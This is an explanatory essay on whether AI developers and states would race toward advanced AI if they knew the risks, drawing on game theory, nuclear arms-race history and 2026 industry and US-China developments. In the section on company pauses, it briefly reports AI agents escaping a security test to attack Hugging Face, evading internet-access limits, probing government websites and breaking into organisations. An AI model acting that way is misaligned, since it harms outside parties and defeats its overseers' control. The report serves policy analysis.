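Suppose two states, A and B, can each offset a dollar of the other's arms spending with 50 cents of their own. If A spends an extra \$100 million, B responds with \$50 million, A responds with \$25 million, and so on, so their combined extra spending never exceeds \$200 million. If offsetting a dollar costs \$1.20 instead, each response is larger than the last and spending keeps growing.

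Knowing whether attackers or defenders have the advantage can reduce or increase the danger of war. In 1914 European leaders believed that attackers had the advantage, but trench warfare soon showed that defenders did. Jervis thinks that if the leaders had known this beforehand, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of into enemy territory. In the 1950s, by contrast, the superpowers relied on bombers and missiles that a surprise attack could destroy. He thinks the decade would have been more dangerous if leaders had understood this, because they would have felt more pressure to strike first.

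Outsiders can't easily tell military AI from civilian AI, so if a small lead also brings a decisive strategic advantage, AI could fall into the most dangerous of the four categories. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrents would survive AGI, defence is easier than many people fear, and a state that falls behind can safely wait for better evidence.

### What a rational rival would infer

States can also compete without misreading anything. In *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, Glaser (1997) calls the security dilemma the rational foundation of the spiral model. A state that wants only safety may have good reason to arm, because it can't be sure of its rival's aims and a wrong guess could be fatal. Glaser uses the term "suboptimal arming" for a build-up that doesn't suit a state's actual situation.

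*Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (Kydd, 1997) shows that a build-up should make a rival more fearful even if the rival reasons without bias. Suppose the risk in the example race game is 0.5, and A thinks there is an 85 percent chance that B wants only safety and would pause. Otherwise, B is determined to win and would race whatever A did. B then builds an enormous data centre. A believes that a safety-seeking B would do this 40 percent of the time, and a B determined to win 90 percent of the time. A's trust should then fall to 72 percent, still above the two thirds A needs to pause. A second data centre would lower it to 53 percent, and A would race.

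Acheson's mistake would speed this up. If A wrongly believed that a safety-seeking B would build only 10 percent of the time, A's trust in B would fall to 39 percent after B built its first data centre.

Correct reasoning also limits spirals. A safety-seeking B would build both data centres only 16 percent of the time. If B didn't build the first one, A's trust would rise to 97 percent. On average, A's trust in a safety-seeking B would rise slightly, from 85 to 87 percent. In his 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, Kydd argues that rational states' beliefs about each other usually move towards the truth, so lasting mistrust suggests that at least one of them deserves it.

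A safety-seeking state can also prove its aims with a gesture that an aggressive one would find too costly. Suppose the developers play the example race game twice, with a risk of 0.5 each time, and a catastrophe costs them only that round's payoff. Without trust, both race twice. B could instead pause alone in the first round so that A will trust it in the second:

- If B wants safety, it gives up 20 in the first round and gains 30 in the second, because the developers pause together.
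- If B values winning at 150 instead of 100, it gives up 32.5 and gains 32.5, because it races while A pauses.

When the rounds matter equally, faking the gesture is just barely worthwhile for the second kind of B. If every payoff in the first round is 20 percent larger, it would lose 39 by making the gesture, so it races instead and reveals which kind it is. A safety-seeking B would lose only 24 and still come out ahead. If the first round matters less than the second, the gesture is worthwhile for both kinds of B, so it doesn't distinguish them.

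This is discouraging if the last stage of AI development matters far more than any earlier one, because a developer that planned to race at the end could show almost any restraint before then without losing much. Honest developers may struggle to signal their intentions, since Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, warns that signals requiring large sacrifices might be incompatible with competitive success.

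### Races that began with an error

The United States has twice rushed to build a dangerous weapon because it wrongly feared that a rival was doing the same. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) describes both cases, drawing on Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb and the memoir of Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear analyst at RAND.

Physicists such as Leo Szilard feared a German atomic bomb because German scientists had been the first to split a heavy atom. Szilard and Einstein urged President Roosevelt to act in August 1939, and Roosevelt approved an atomic programme in October 1941. In June 1942 German leaders decided against a crash programme of their own. They expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and needed the workers and materials elsewhere.

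The Americans were therefore wrong about Germany's programme but right about its aims. Knowing Hitler's aims perfectly would only have strengthened their case for a bomb. Belfield accepts that the physicists were arguably right to start work on one, given what they knew.

Learning that there was no German bomb to deter didn't stop most of the Manhattan Project's scientists either. Joseph Rotblat, who found out in late 1944, was the only one to resign. A reader of Belfield's essay points out that Rotblat's colleagues had the same information, and suggests that people who have invested heavily in a race become much less likely to abandon it.

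The second error was the "missile gap". In 1958 the US Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred intercontinental missiles within about three years, enough to destroy most American bombers in a surprise attack. A secret 1961 estimate found that the Soviet Union had four, while the United States had about forty. Soviet leaders had passed up their only chance to build a force that could disarm the United States. For Ellsberg, this all but disproved the idea that they were pursuing world conquest as Hitler had.

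Soviet leaders knew the true number. Nikita Khrushchev had boasted that his country was turning out missiles like sausages, which fits Fearon's point that states have reason to exaggerate their strength. American secrecy then prolonged the error. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022), officials sidelined doubts from the Army and Navy and kept the real state of Soviet forces secret for years.

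In October 1961 an American official made clear in a speech that the United States knew there was no missile gap, but this did not calm the rivalry. Belfield says the Soviets took the speech as a deliberate humiliation of Khrushchev. Nine days after the speech, they tested the most powerful nuclear weapon ever exploded.

Misperception can also ruin a pause that one side is keeping. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, but Soviet leaders assumed the United States would cheat on the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. Partly for that reason, they violated the treaty and built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

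These cases don't show that states usually overestimate their rivals. American officials expected the Soviet Union to need a decade to build its first atomic bomb, but it took about four years. Some readers criticised Belfield for hindsight and for his choice of cases. He replied that he meant the cases as cautionary tales and wasn't claiming that either kind of error is more common.

### Is China's government racing for AGI?

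Belfield thought the most likely future mistake was an American sprint to AGI prompted by fear of a Chinese one. Whether such a sprint would be a mistake depends partly on what China's government wants.

China's published plans mostly concern using AI throughout the economy. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets of more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's Politburo that AI development should be strongly oriented towards applications. On this reading, the Chinese government mainly wants more productive factories and better public services, and the United States would have no rival government in a race to superintelligence.

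The other reading gives more weight to Chinese companies and to what the government could do with them. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said in September 2025 that artificial superintelligence was the ultimate goal. DeepSeek's founder has also described AGI as his company's aim. The Chinese companies that used fraudulent accounts to learn from Anthropic's models were evidently eager to catch up. If the government decided that superintelligence mattered, it could direct these companies to pursue it, and the self-reliance in chips that Xi also called for would help. The government could also be running a secret project that its published plan leaves out.

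The first reading fits China's stated policy better, but much of what outsiders can see fits both. A government interested only in practical applications would still want its own chips and better models, and so would one following the strategy Mueller describes, which is to let the United States reach AGI first and then copy it. Belfield suggests looking for leading researchers who suddenly stop publishing, and tracking government spending and computing use. Even then, mistakes are likely. Missy Cummings, an AI expert cited in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that countries can fake advances in AI relatively easily and so lead others to chase abilities that may not be achievable.

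American aims look less ambiguous to Chinese leaders. Trump's talk of winning superintelligence gives them reason to expect a race, whatever they wanted before. If they respond with a crash programme, Americans may see it as proof that China had been racing all along.

### What would vanish if each side knew the other's aims

To measure how much of a race is misperception, one can ask how much of it would remain if every actor knew the others' aims. Suppose 60 percent of developers want only safety and the rest would race whatever anyone else did. In the example race game with a risk of 0.5, all of them race if they can't tell each other apart, because 60 percent is less than the two thirds needed for a pause. If they all knew each other's aims, a joint pause would be possible in the 36 percent of pairs in which both want safety, and the other 64 percent would still race. If the risk were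 0.1, knowing the others' aims would change nothing, because every developer would do better by racing, whatever the others did.

Two states that both want safety may also keep competing. Jervis calls this a "deep" security dilemma. Both would give up any chance of expansion in return for safety, but new technology, shifting power or their own demands make it impossible for both to be safe. For example, if each feels safe only when it is ahead, they can't both be satisfied, however well they understand each other. Leaders also can't guarantee what their successors will want.

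If China's government wants AI mainly for its economy, American leaders who knew this would no longer fear a Chinese government sprint. Competition with Chinese companies would continue. American leaders would also have to ask whether China's aims would change once it believed the United States was close to a decisive strategic advantage.

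## Nuclear arms racing after both sides knew the danger

The United States and the Soviet Union kept building nuclear weapons for decades after their leaders knew that an all-out war would ruin both countries. Their arms race is the closest historical case to a race in which everyone knows the danger, although misperception drove parts of it, such as the American response to the supposed missile gap.

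### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Several American physicists and officials wanted to respond with a hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic bomb to set off a much larger explosion by nuclear fusion. The General Advisory Committee (1949), a group of scientists under J. Robert Oppenheimer who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission, met that October to consider the idea. They expected the weapon to release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as existing bombs, with its power limited only by the difficulty of delivering it. They thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of success within five years, but all eight members at the meeting opposed an all-out effort.

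They objected to a weapon so large that its main use would be to kill civilians, not to nuclear weapons in general. In the same report they asked for more work on battlefield atomic bombs and complained that the country might be producing too little nuclear material.

The members disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six, including Oppenheimer, wanted it to give up the hydrogen bomb unconditionally. They argued that American atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate if the Soviet Union ever used a hydrogen bomb. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi instead proposed a joint pledge with other countries. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because other countries would probably detect the tests needed to develop such a weapon.

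In January 1950 President Truman decided to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, reconstructed the decision for The New York Review of Books in 1982. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had persuaded Truman that it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union alone to have the bomb, and that American restraint would not stop others from developing it. The final meeting lasted seven minutes. Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, his advisers nodded, and he said that in that case there was no choice.

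This reasoning shows only that racing is the best reply to a rival that races, not whether the two countries could have kept a joint pledge. Bundy thinks Truman was right to prefer building the weapon to giving it up alone, but points out that nobody offered him the third option of a joint pledge.

There were many reasons for the omission. The scientists kept their advice secret, and the officials who prepared the decision stuck to their own agencies' agendas. Oppenheimer warned that any plan with weaker controls than the existing American proposal would cause too much dissent to win approval in time. Bundy gives most weight to Truman and his advisers already fearing the Soviet Union, while the hydrogen bomb was a danger nobody had yet seen. An offer could also prevent the weapon only if both sides accepted it before the first test. The engineer Vannevar Bush pressed that point in 1952, but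 by then the American programme had too much momentum. The United States held its first full test that November, and the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear weapon less than a year later.

Making the offer might have done the United States little military harm. According to Bundy, the physicist Herbert York compared the two countries' tests and concluded that the Americans could have waited for the first Soviet one and still had time to catch up. In the example race game at a risk of 0.5, this would be like raising the payoff for pausing alone from 10 to perhaps 28, close to the 30 from a joint race. To justify pausing, a developer would then need only a one in six chance that its rival would pause, instead of two in three. The political harm would have been much greater. Bundy doubts that any president who chose to wait could have escaped damage from an apparent Soviet breakthrough.

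Stalin might well have refused Fermi and Rabi's proposal even if the Americans had made it. Bundy found no evidence that the Soviets hesitated. Eisenhower and Sagdeev note in *Sakharov in His Own Words* that Andrei Sakharov, the physicist who did most to create the Soviet hydrogen bomb, expressed no regret in his memoirs because the weapon had seemed essential to national security at the time. The Soviet Union had also rejected the American plan of 1946, which would have put every dangerous nuclear facility under an international authority. Gordon Arneson, who advised the US secretary of state on atomic energy, told an interviewer for the Truman Library that Soviet leaders feared inspectors would discover how weak their country was. Fermi and Rabi's proposal needed no inspectors, but neither government ever raised it with the other. American leaders had read a clear warning about the weapon,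 but they built it without finding out whether both sides would stop.

### The build-up

The table gives approximate numbers of warheads. The American figures come from declassified records, and the Soviet and Russian ones are outside estimates.

| Year | United States | Soviet Union or Russia |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 300 | 5 |
| 1960 | 18,600 | 1,600 |
| 1967 (American peak) | 31,300 | 8,400 |
| 1986 (Soviet peak) | 23,300 | 40,000 |
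| 2023 | 3,700 | 4,500 |

Leaders understood the danger well before either peak. In 1955, in a speech that Bundy quotes, Winston Churchill said that the hydrogen bomb had placed mankind in a situation "both measureless and laden with doom". In November 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev jointly declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. A joint declaration is about as close to common knowledge as two governments can get, and they made this one when their combined arsenals were near their largest.

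### Why they kept building

Jervis's *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989) argued that nuclear competition made no sense because nobody can win an all-out nuclear war. Avey's *Just Like Yesterday* (2023) explains that, on this view, the impossibility of victory makes states safer, gives them less reason to compete for allies and territory, and allows them to stop racing. Extra warheads add nothing once a state can absorb an attack and still destroy the attacker.

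The superpowers did not behave that way, and political scientists disagree about why. One explanation is that the ability to retaliate is hard to acquire and can be lost. Lieber and Press, summarising their book *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* for the Statecraft Lab at the University of Virginia, point out that the Soviet Union needed more than a decade of arms racing before it could reliably strike back at the United States. Suppose a country has 200 missiles and its rival could destroy 95 percent of them in a surprise attack, leaving ten. If the rival's missiles become accurate enough to destroy 99 percent, only two survive, and the country would need 1,000 missiles for ten to survive. A state that wants only to deter an attack may therefore have to keep building missiles.

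The same arithmetic can give the other side a reason to seek an advantage. The United States invested in more accurate missiles and ways to track Soviet submarines, which could have limited the damage it suffered in a war. Green (2020) argues in *The revolution that failed* that such efforts also brought peacetime benefits, such as fewer crises and stronger alliances. His earlier work with Austin Long found that Soviet leaders in the later Cold War were not confident that they could always retaliate. If so, they didn't fully believe in the stalemate that was supposed to make the race pointless.

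Leaders also expected the stronger side to get its way without a war. *NSC 68*, a 1950 National Security Council strategy paper, warned that the Soviet Union might put far more pressure on the rest of the world if it developed a hydrogen bomb first. When Sakharov asked Nikita Khrushchev not to carry out a test that Sakharov considered unnecessary, Khrushchev replied that the Soviet Union had to conduct its policies "from a position of strength". American leaders had promised to defend Western Europe, with nuclear weapons if necessary, but allies had reason to doubt they would keep that promise if it meant losing American cities. A nuclear advantage that might save some of those cities made the promise easier to believe.

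Domestic interests pushed in the same direction. Bundy describes how a few physicists, the commissioner Lewis Strauss and Senator Brien McMahon campaigned for the hydrogen bomb while its opponents hardly lobbied. McMahon hinted that Congress would react badly if Truman refused. The air force disliked Oppenheimer's interest in battlefield weapons and air defence partly because these competed with its bombers for money and nuclear material. Such rivalries can help explain why the American arsenal grew from about 300 warheads to 31,000, far more than retaliation required, but they explain less well why two countries with very different political systems both built so many.

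Finally, each side doubted that the other accepted being vulnerable. In his *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss advised against unilaterally giving up any weapon that an enemy could reasonably be expected to have. A state that knows a war would be ruinous can't be sure its rival agrees, and if the rival thinks it can win, the state may need to convince it otherwise.

Perkovich (2021), in *Nuclear Revolution Theory Survives Attack*, objects that Green attacks a straw-man version of the theory. Jervis's claim was about what rational leaders should have done, so decades of racing can't refute it. Two missiles that survive a surprise attack could still destroy two cities, so no sensible leader would start a war based on calculations about such an attack. But the critics' evidence is still relevant to what informed actors do. Leaders agreed that an all-out war would be a disaster, but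 they still disagreed about whether more weapons would make one less likely, protect their allies or improve their bargaining position.

### What made restraint possible

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Fear of retaliation explains much of this restraint, which is easy to monitor because everyone would know at once if it ended. But that fear can't explain why the United States held back while it alone had the bomb, or later in Korea. Allies may have helped restrain it. When Truman suggested in late 1950 that he might use atomic weapons in Korea, the British prime minister flew to Washington and obtained a statement that Truman hoped never to need them.

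Limits on building were harder to reach because states could cheat in secret. The first agreements covered activities that outsiders could observe. The 1963 ban on atmospheric tests required no inspectors, and Fermi and Rabi had expected the same of their pledge. A 1972 treaty restricted each side to two sites for defence against long-range missiles, and satellites could see the large radars such defences needed. Limiting defences also left both populations easier to destroy, which is desirable under Jervis's theory because each side had less reason to add missiles if the other could not shoot them down.

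The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles went further, because Gorbachev accepted inspectors on Soviet territory. The two countries eliminated all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, nearly 2,700 in total. A complete ban is easier to verify than a limit, since finding a single missile proves a violation. Later treaties limited long-range weapons and relied on inspections too. *New START on the Brink* (Liang and Kimball, 2026) credits these bilateral agreements with the dramatic fall in both stockpiles.

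Verification was not always necessary for arms cuts, though. The American stockpile fell by a quarter between 1967 and 1986 without any treaty requiring it, as the armed forces retired older weapons. In 1991 George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev each announced that they would withdraw thousands of short-range weapons, without inspections. The rivalry was ending by then, so each side had less to fear if the other cheated. Verification was also not enough to preserve a treaty that one side no longer wanted. The United States left the missile-defence treaty in 2002 because it wanted to build defences, not because it had caught Russia cheating.

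### After New START

The last of these treaties, New START, took effect in 2011. It limited each side to 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, which reduced confidence. Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an American assessment that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024.

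In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year, without verification. Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without an American reply, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026). For the first time in more than half a century, no agreement limited the two largest nuclear arsenals. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discusses reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. The Kremlin said that any extension would have to be formal. When asked whether the two countries had agreed to keep to the old terms, the White House spokeswoman said "Not to my knowledge", according to *US urges three-way Russia, China nuclear deal, after treaty ends* (Hürriyet Daily News).

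The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* recounts that a week after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister said his country would respect its limits as long as the United States did. This is conditional cooperation, which is hard to practice when neither side can inspect the other. Satellite images show how many missile silos a country has, but not how many warheads are on each missile.

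The Trump administration wants China to take part in any new agreement, which makes one harder to reach. TRT World's *US holds high-level nuclear talks with Russia and China in Geneva* reports that China's arsenal has grown from about 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600, but that its ambassador said it was neither fair nor realistic to expect China to join three-way talks because its arsenal was "not in the same league". American officials worry about facing two large rivals at once, while China has little reason to accept limits that would make its inferiority permanent. All three countries can agree about the danger of war and still disagree about what limits would be fair.

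Their leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls this useful but woefully insufficient. The same countries, with Britain and France, had made a similar declaration in 2022, and negotiations on limits had still not begun.

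### How far the comparison extends to AI

As Hunter Ash pointed out, a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, which makes the Cold War weaker evidence that informed actors would race to build AI. Leaders who knew that a nuclear war would ruin them could keep building and count on nobody starting one. Because of false alarms and crises, building always carried some danger, but few leaders thought that the next thousand warheads had a 50 percent chance of killing everyone. Their situation was closer to the example race game's prisoner's dilemma, with a risk of 0.1, than to its assurance game.

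The same difference also removes the main source of nuclear restraint, because a threat to retaliate can't deter an accident with a rival's AI. Restraint has to begin before anyone builds the system, and the superpowers failed to restrain themselves at that stage in 1950.

After Hiroshima, it was clear that nuclear weapons worked, and tests showed how powerful hydrogen bombs were. But experts still disagree about whether advanced AI would cause a catastrophe, so leaders who want to race can more easily dismiss the warnings. Other countries could also detect hydrogen bomb tests, whereas training a dangerous AI system produces no explosion to detect. Large data centres are easier to find than hidden warheads, but it is harder to check what runs inside them.

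Oppenheimer's committee also wrote that the hydrogen bomb had no foreseeable civilian use, so giving it up would not have meant losing medicines or profits. AI could bring both, so a pause would mean giving up more. But a government can limit all the AI developers in its own country by law, and nobody could do that to the superpowers.

Whether states would race may depend most on how much a lead is worth. York thought that the United States could have let the Soviet Union test first and still caught up. A country with far fewer warheads than its rival can also still deter an attack. If a small lead in AI would give its holder a decisive strategic advantage, waiting is much more dangerous than it was in 1950. If not, a state could more safely wait for a joint agreement, though there might not be long to reach one. The Soviet Union rejected inspections in 1946 and accepted the missile treaty's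 far-reaching inspections 41 years later.

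## What AI developers and governments have done since acknowledging the risk

In May 2023 Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who head the leading AI companies, signed a one-sentence public statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Oppenheimer's committee, by contrast, had warned about the hydrogen bomb in a secret report. Since 2023 company heads have said much more about the danger, some companies have held back for a time, and the American and Chinese governments have started to talk, but nobody has signed a binding agreement to slow down.

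### What the company heads say

The 2023 statement did not commit its signatories to any action, so people who planned to race could sign it as easily as people who hoped to stop.

Another letter that spring asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Musk signed it in March and announced his own AI company, xAI, in July. No leading company had taken up the pause, so his decision doesn't show whether he would have gone ahead even if the others had stopped.

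Fudenberg and Koh recount that at Davos in January 2026, Amodei agreed with Hassabis about a joint pause. Amodei said he would prefer one and thought it would be better for the world, but that it was very hard to get "an enforceable agreement where they slow down and we slow down". Fudenberg and Koh conclude that each firm would probably slow down if its rivals did, which is the third answer. Less hopefully, Amodei's words could also describe a prisoner's dilemma, in which developers would prefer a joint pause but need an enforcer to keep it. In an assurance game, an agreement needs no enforcement if everyone believes the others will keep it. However, Amodei may have meant only that he could not check whether the others had slowed down.

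Such answers are weak evidence because people can give them without committing to anything. Suppose an interviewer asks company heads whether they would join a pause, and 90 percent of those who would join say yes, as do 60 percent of those who would secretly keep going. If a company head is equally likely to be either kind, a "yes" has only a 60 percent chance of being sincere.

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic unilaterally committed to admitting evaluators, Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, and Musk posted that Amodei was right. Developers in an assurance game might begin to cooperate this way, since evaluators can show each company how far its rivals have got. But a company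 can admit evaluators without slowing down. According to Fudenberg and Koh, the computer scientists' open letter calls for an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development.

Fudenberg and Koh also mention critics, including the writer Cory Doctorow, who warn that government intervention might mainly protect the leading companies. A rule that held everyone to the same pace could preserve a leader's position and save it the cost of building the next model. If this motive alone explained companies' positions, the leaders would support a slowdown and the others would resist it. Neither Meta nor xAI had the leading model that September, yet xAI's Musk supported Amodei and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, did not.

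Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). A month earlier, he had stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). He may simply want to win, but his reply would also make sense if he thinks each company can make its own models safe no matter how fast the others go. Because he may disagree with Amodei about the danger, his refusal is weak evidence of what he would do if he agreed.

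### Could companies legally agree to slow down?

Competition law gives companies another reason not to make a deal, even if they all want one. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A promise among rivals to delay their next models could look like an ordinary agreement to restrict output.

Authorities have previously pursued companies for agreeing to hold back technology. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required.

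Those agreements kept cars dirtier, whereas an AI pause would aim to make products safer, but American courts have not been very receptive to safety as a defence for restricting competition. An engineers' association once forbade its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that cheap work would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). It reasoned that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and that anyone who thought competition was harmful in some industry had to make that case to Congress.

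A company head who says "I would pause if the others did" may be sincere and still unable to arrange a pause with them because of antitrust law. But antitrust law doesn't stop a company from slowing down alone, and it generally allows rivals to lobby together for a law that binds all of them. Congress could also exempt safety agreements, and Amodei's proposal for coordination within the industry would probably need such an exemption. If fear of antitrust were the main obstacle, the companies should be pressing very hard for a binding law or an exemption.

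### What the companies have done

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in February 2026, as Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses*. Semafor reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The old promise made sense for a developer that thought pausing was best whatever its rivals did. Dropping it is therefore fairly strong evidence that Anthropic, which talks about the danger more than most, does not hold that view. It is much harder to tell whether Anthropic would stop if it trusted its rivals to do the same, or would race anyway. The exception for a large lead is consistent with both, because a developer far ahead of its rivals can wait without their cooperation. Anthropic may also believe that a less careful company would take its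 place, reasoning that Tan calls the saviour premium. It would also lose customers by pausing, and that alone might explain the decision.

OpenAI paused some training twice in 2026 without waiting for its rivals. In July, its agents broke out of a security test and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Axios reported that in August OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In late September, it paused training of its most capable models again. The Press Trust of India connects the second pause to an agent that got around limits on its internet access during training, while the Associated Press connects it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident it had additional safeguards in place.

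Reuters then reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

OpenAI had reasons to stop that have nothing to do with a shared catastrophe, so its decision is weaker evidence than it appears that informed actors would stop. A company whose agents attack outsiders can face lawsuits, investigations and frightened customers. Most of that harm falls on the company itself, so it would benefit from fixing the problem even if every rival kept going. In the example race game, by contrast, the danger falls on everybody and remains if only one developer stops.

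The first pause also required little sacrifice. In Gan's illustrative model, a month's delay reduces a lab's expected payoff by about 2.75 percent, so two weeks would reduce it by roughly 1.4 percent. An open-ended pause is a bigger sacrifice. On the same figures, three months would reduce the payoff by about 8 percent, and by more if rivals used the time to take customers permanently.

Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. It had recently disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during tests, so it had its own reason to stop and may not have been responding to OpenAI's slowdown. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, with restricted access at first. These launches show that the companies were still competing for customers, but not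 how fast they were training their next models, because a model released in September reflects work done months earlier.

To answer the question properly, an outsider would need to know how much computing power each company used for capability research before and after its rival's announcement. A company willing to slow down if its rival did would have cut that amount, a company determined to win might have raised it, and the labs in Gan's model would have cut it a little. All three would have looked much the same from outside. The Hugging Face pause was also so short that a willing rival would hardly have had time to match it.

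### The American government

American advisers recommended a race well before Trump talked about winning one. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, as Rendall and colleagues note. Trump has since rejected calls to slow AI development. His policy fits the second answer, but it is a poor test of whether states would race if they knew the risk, because he dismisses the danger.

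On 29 September 2026 he nevertheless persuaded six companies to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia accepted four layers of safety controls and audits. The accord sets no penalties and no limit on the speed of development, so a company that intended to race could sign it without changing its plans. Signing may also have helped the companies stay on good terms with the president or delay a stricter law.

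Better safety work could still reduce the danger, but going by Gan's model, it would not be enough. If every lab had to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety while still racing, the chance of catastrophe in the model would fall from 75 to 54 percent. If the labs coordinated their pace, it would be about 4 percent. The accord could do more if auditors learned enough about each company's progress to make a later agreement on speed possible. That would fit the third answer, though the accord does not commit anyone to such an agreement.

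### Talks between the United States and China

A few days before the accord, Trump and Xi agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one says "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one says "AI". Trump's administration uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, so its statement that the two leaders discussed superintelligence may not refer to systems that exceed human ability.

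Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) said the next round of the China-US AI dialogue would be in November. The Taiwanese news site UDN later reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the governments had set it for the 27th. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article published on the 24th, describes the meeting as upcoming. Whether the meeting took place is unconfirmed.

UDN also reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led a first round in September, and that officials were preparing the second through the channels the two countries use for trade talks. Trade diplomacy may therefore be part of the reason for the dialogue, along with fear of AI. Both governments want to preserve a truce over tariffs, and agreeing to talk about AI is an easy way to show goodwill.

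In a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected the US and China to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. He also said they should have no illusions about their differences. Comparing tests could bring their estimates of the danger closer together, which matters if they currently disagree, but it would not show either side whether the other was holding back.

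The incident channel might help with that, but a government that reports a serious accident reveals something about how advanced its models are, so it has a reason to keep quiet just when its rival would most like to know. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding even if neither side slowed down. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, and the Soviet nuclear arsenal kept growing for more than twenty years.

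Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should guard against the risks of AI and always keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump said they had agreed on the value of at least some minimal safeguards but had not defined them. He also said that day that he would not allow strong regulation that held the technology back, as BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports.

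Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decisions that used AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would check this. The agreement limits how armies use AI but not how quickly companies develop it.

### Slowing the other side

The United States has been more willing to slow China's AI development than its own. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, which Chinese companies had been renting in data centres abroad. According to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, had forecast that these rentals would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and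 smuggled chips another 7 percent. If the United States managed to close off both, China would lose well over a third of the advanced computing power it was expected to have.

A country could use the extra lead to be more careful, but Bessent has given a different reason for wanting it. In UDN's *美中爭奪AI霸權仍達共識 川習同意重大軍事決策須有人類把關*, he says that American laboratories must stay ahead because their lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and that the military understanding with China won't affect the competition. His position fits the view that informed states would race anyway, but it also fits a government that sees the main danger in its rival's AI and has not accepted that its own could cause a catastrophe.

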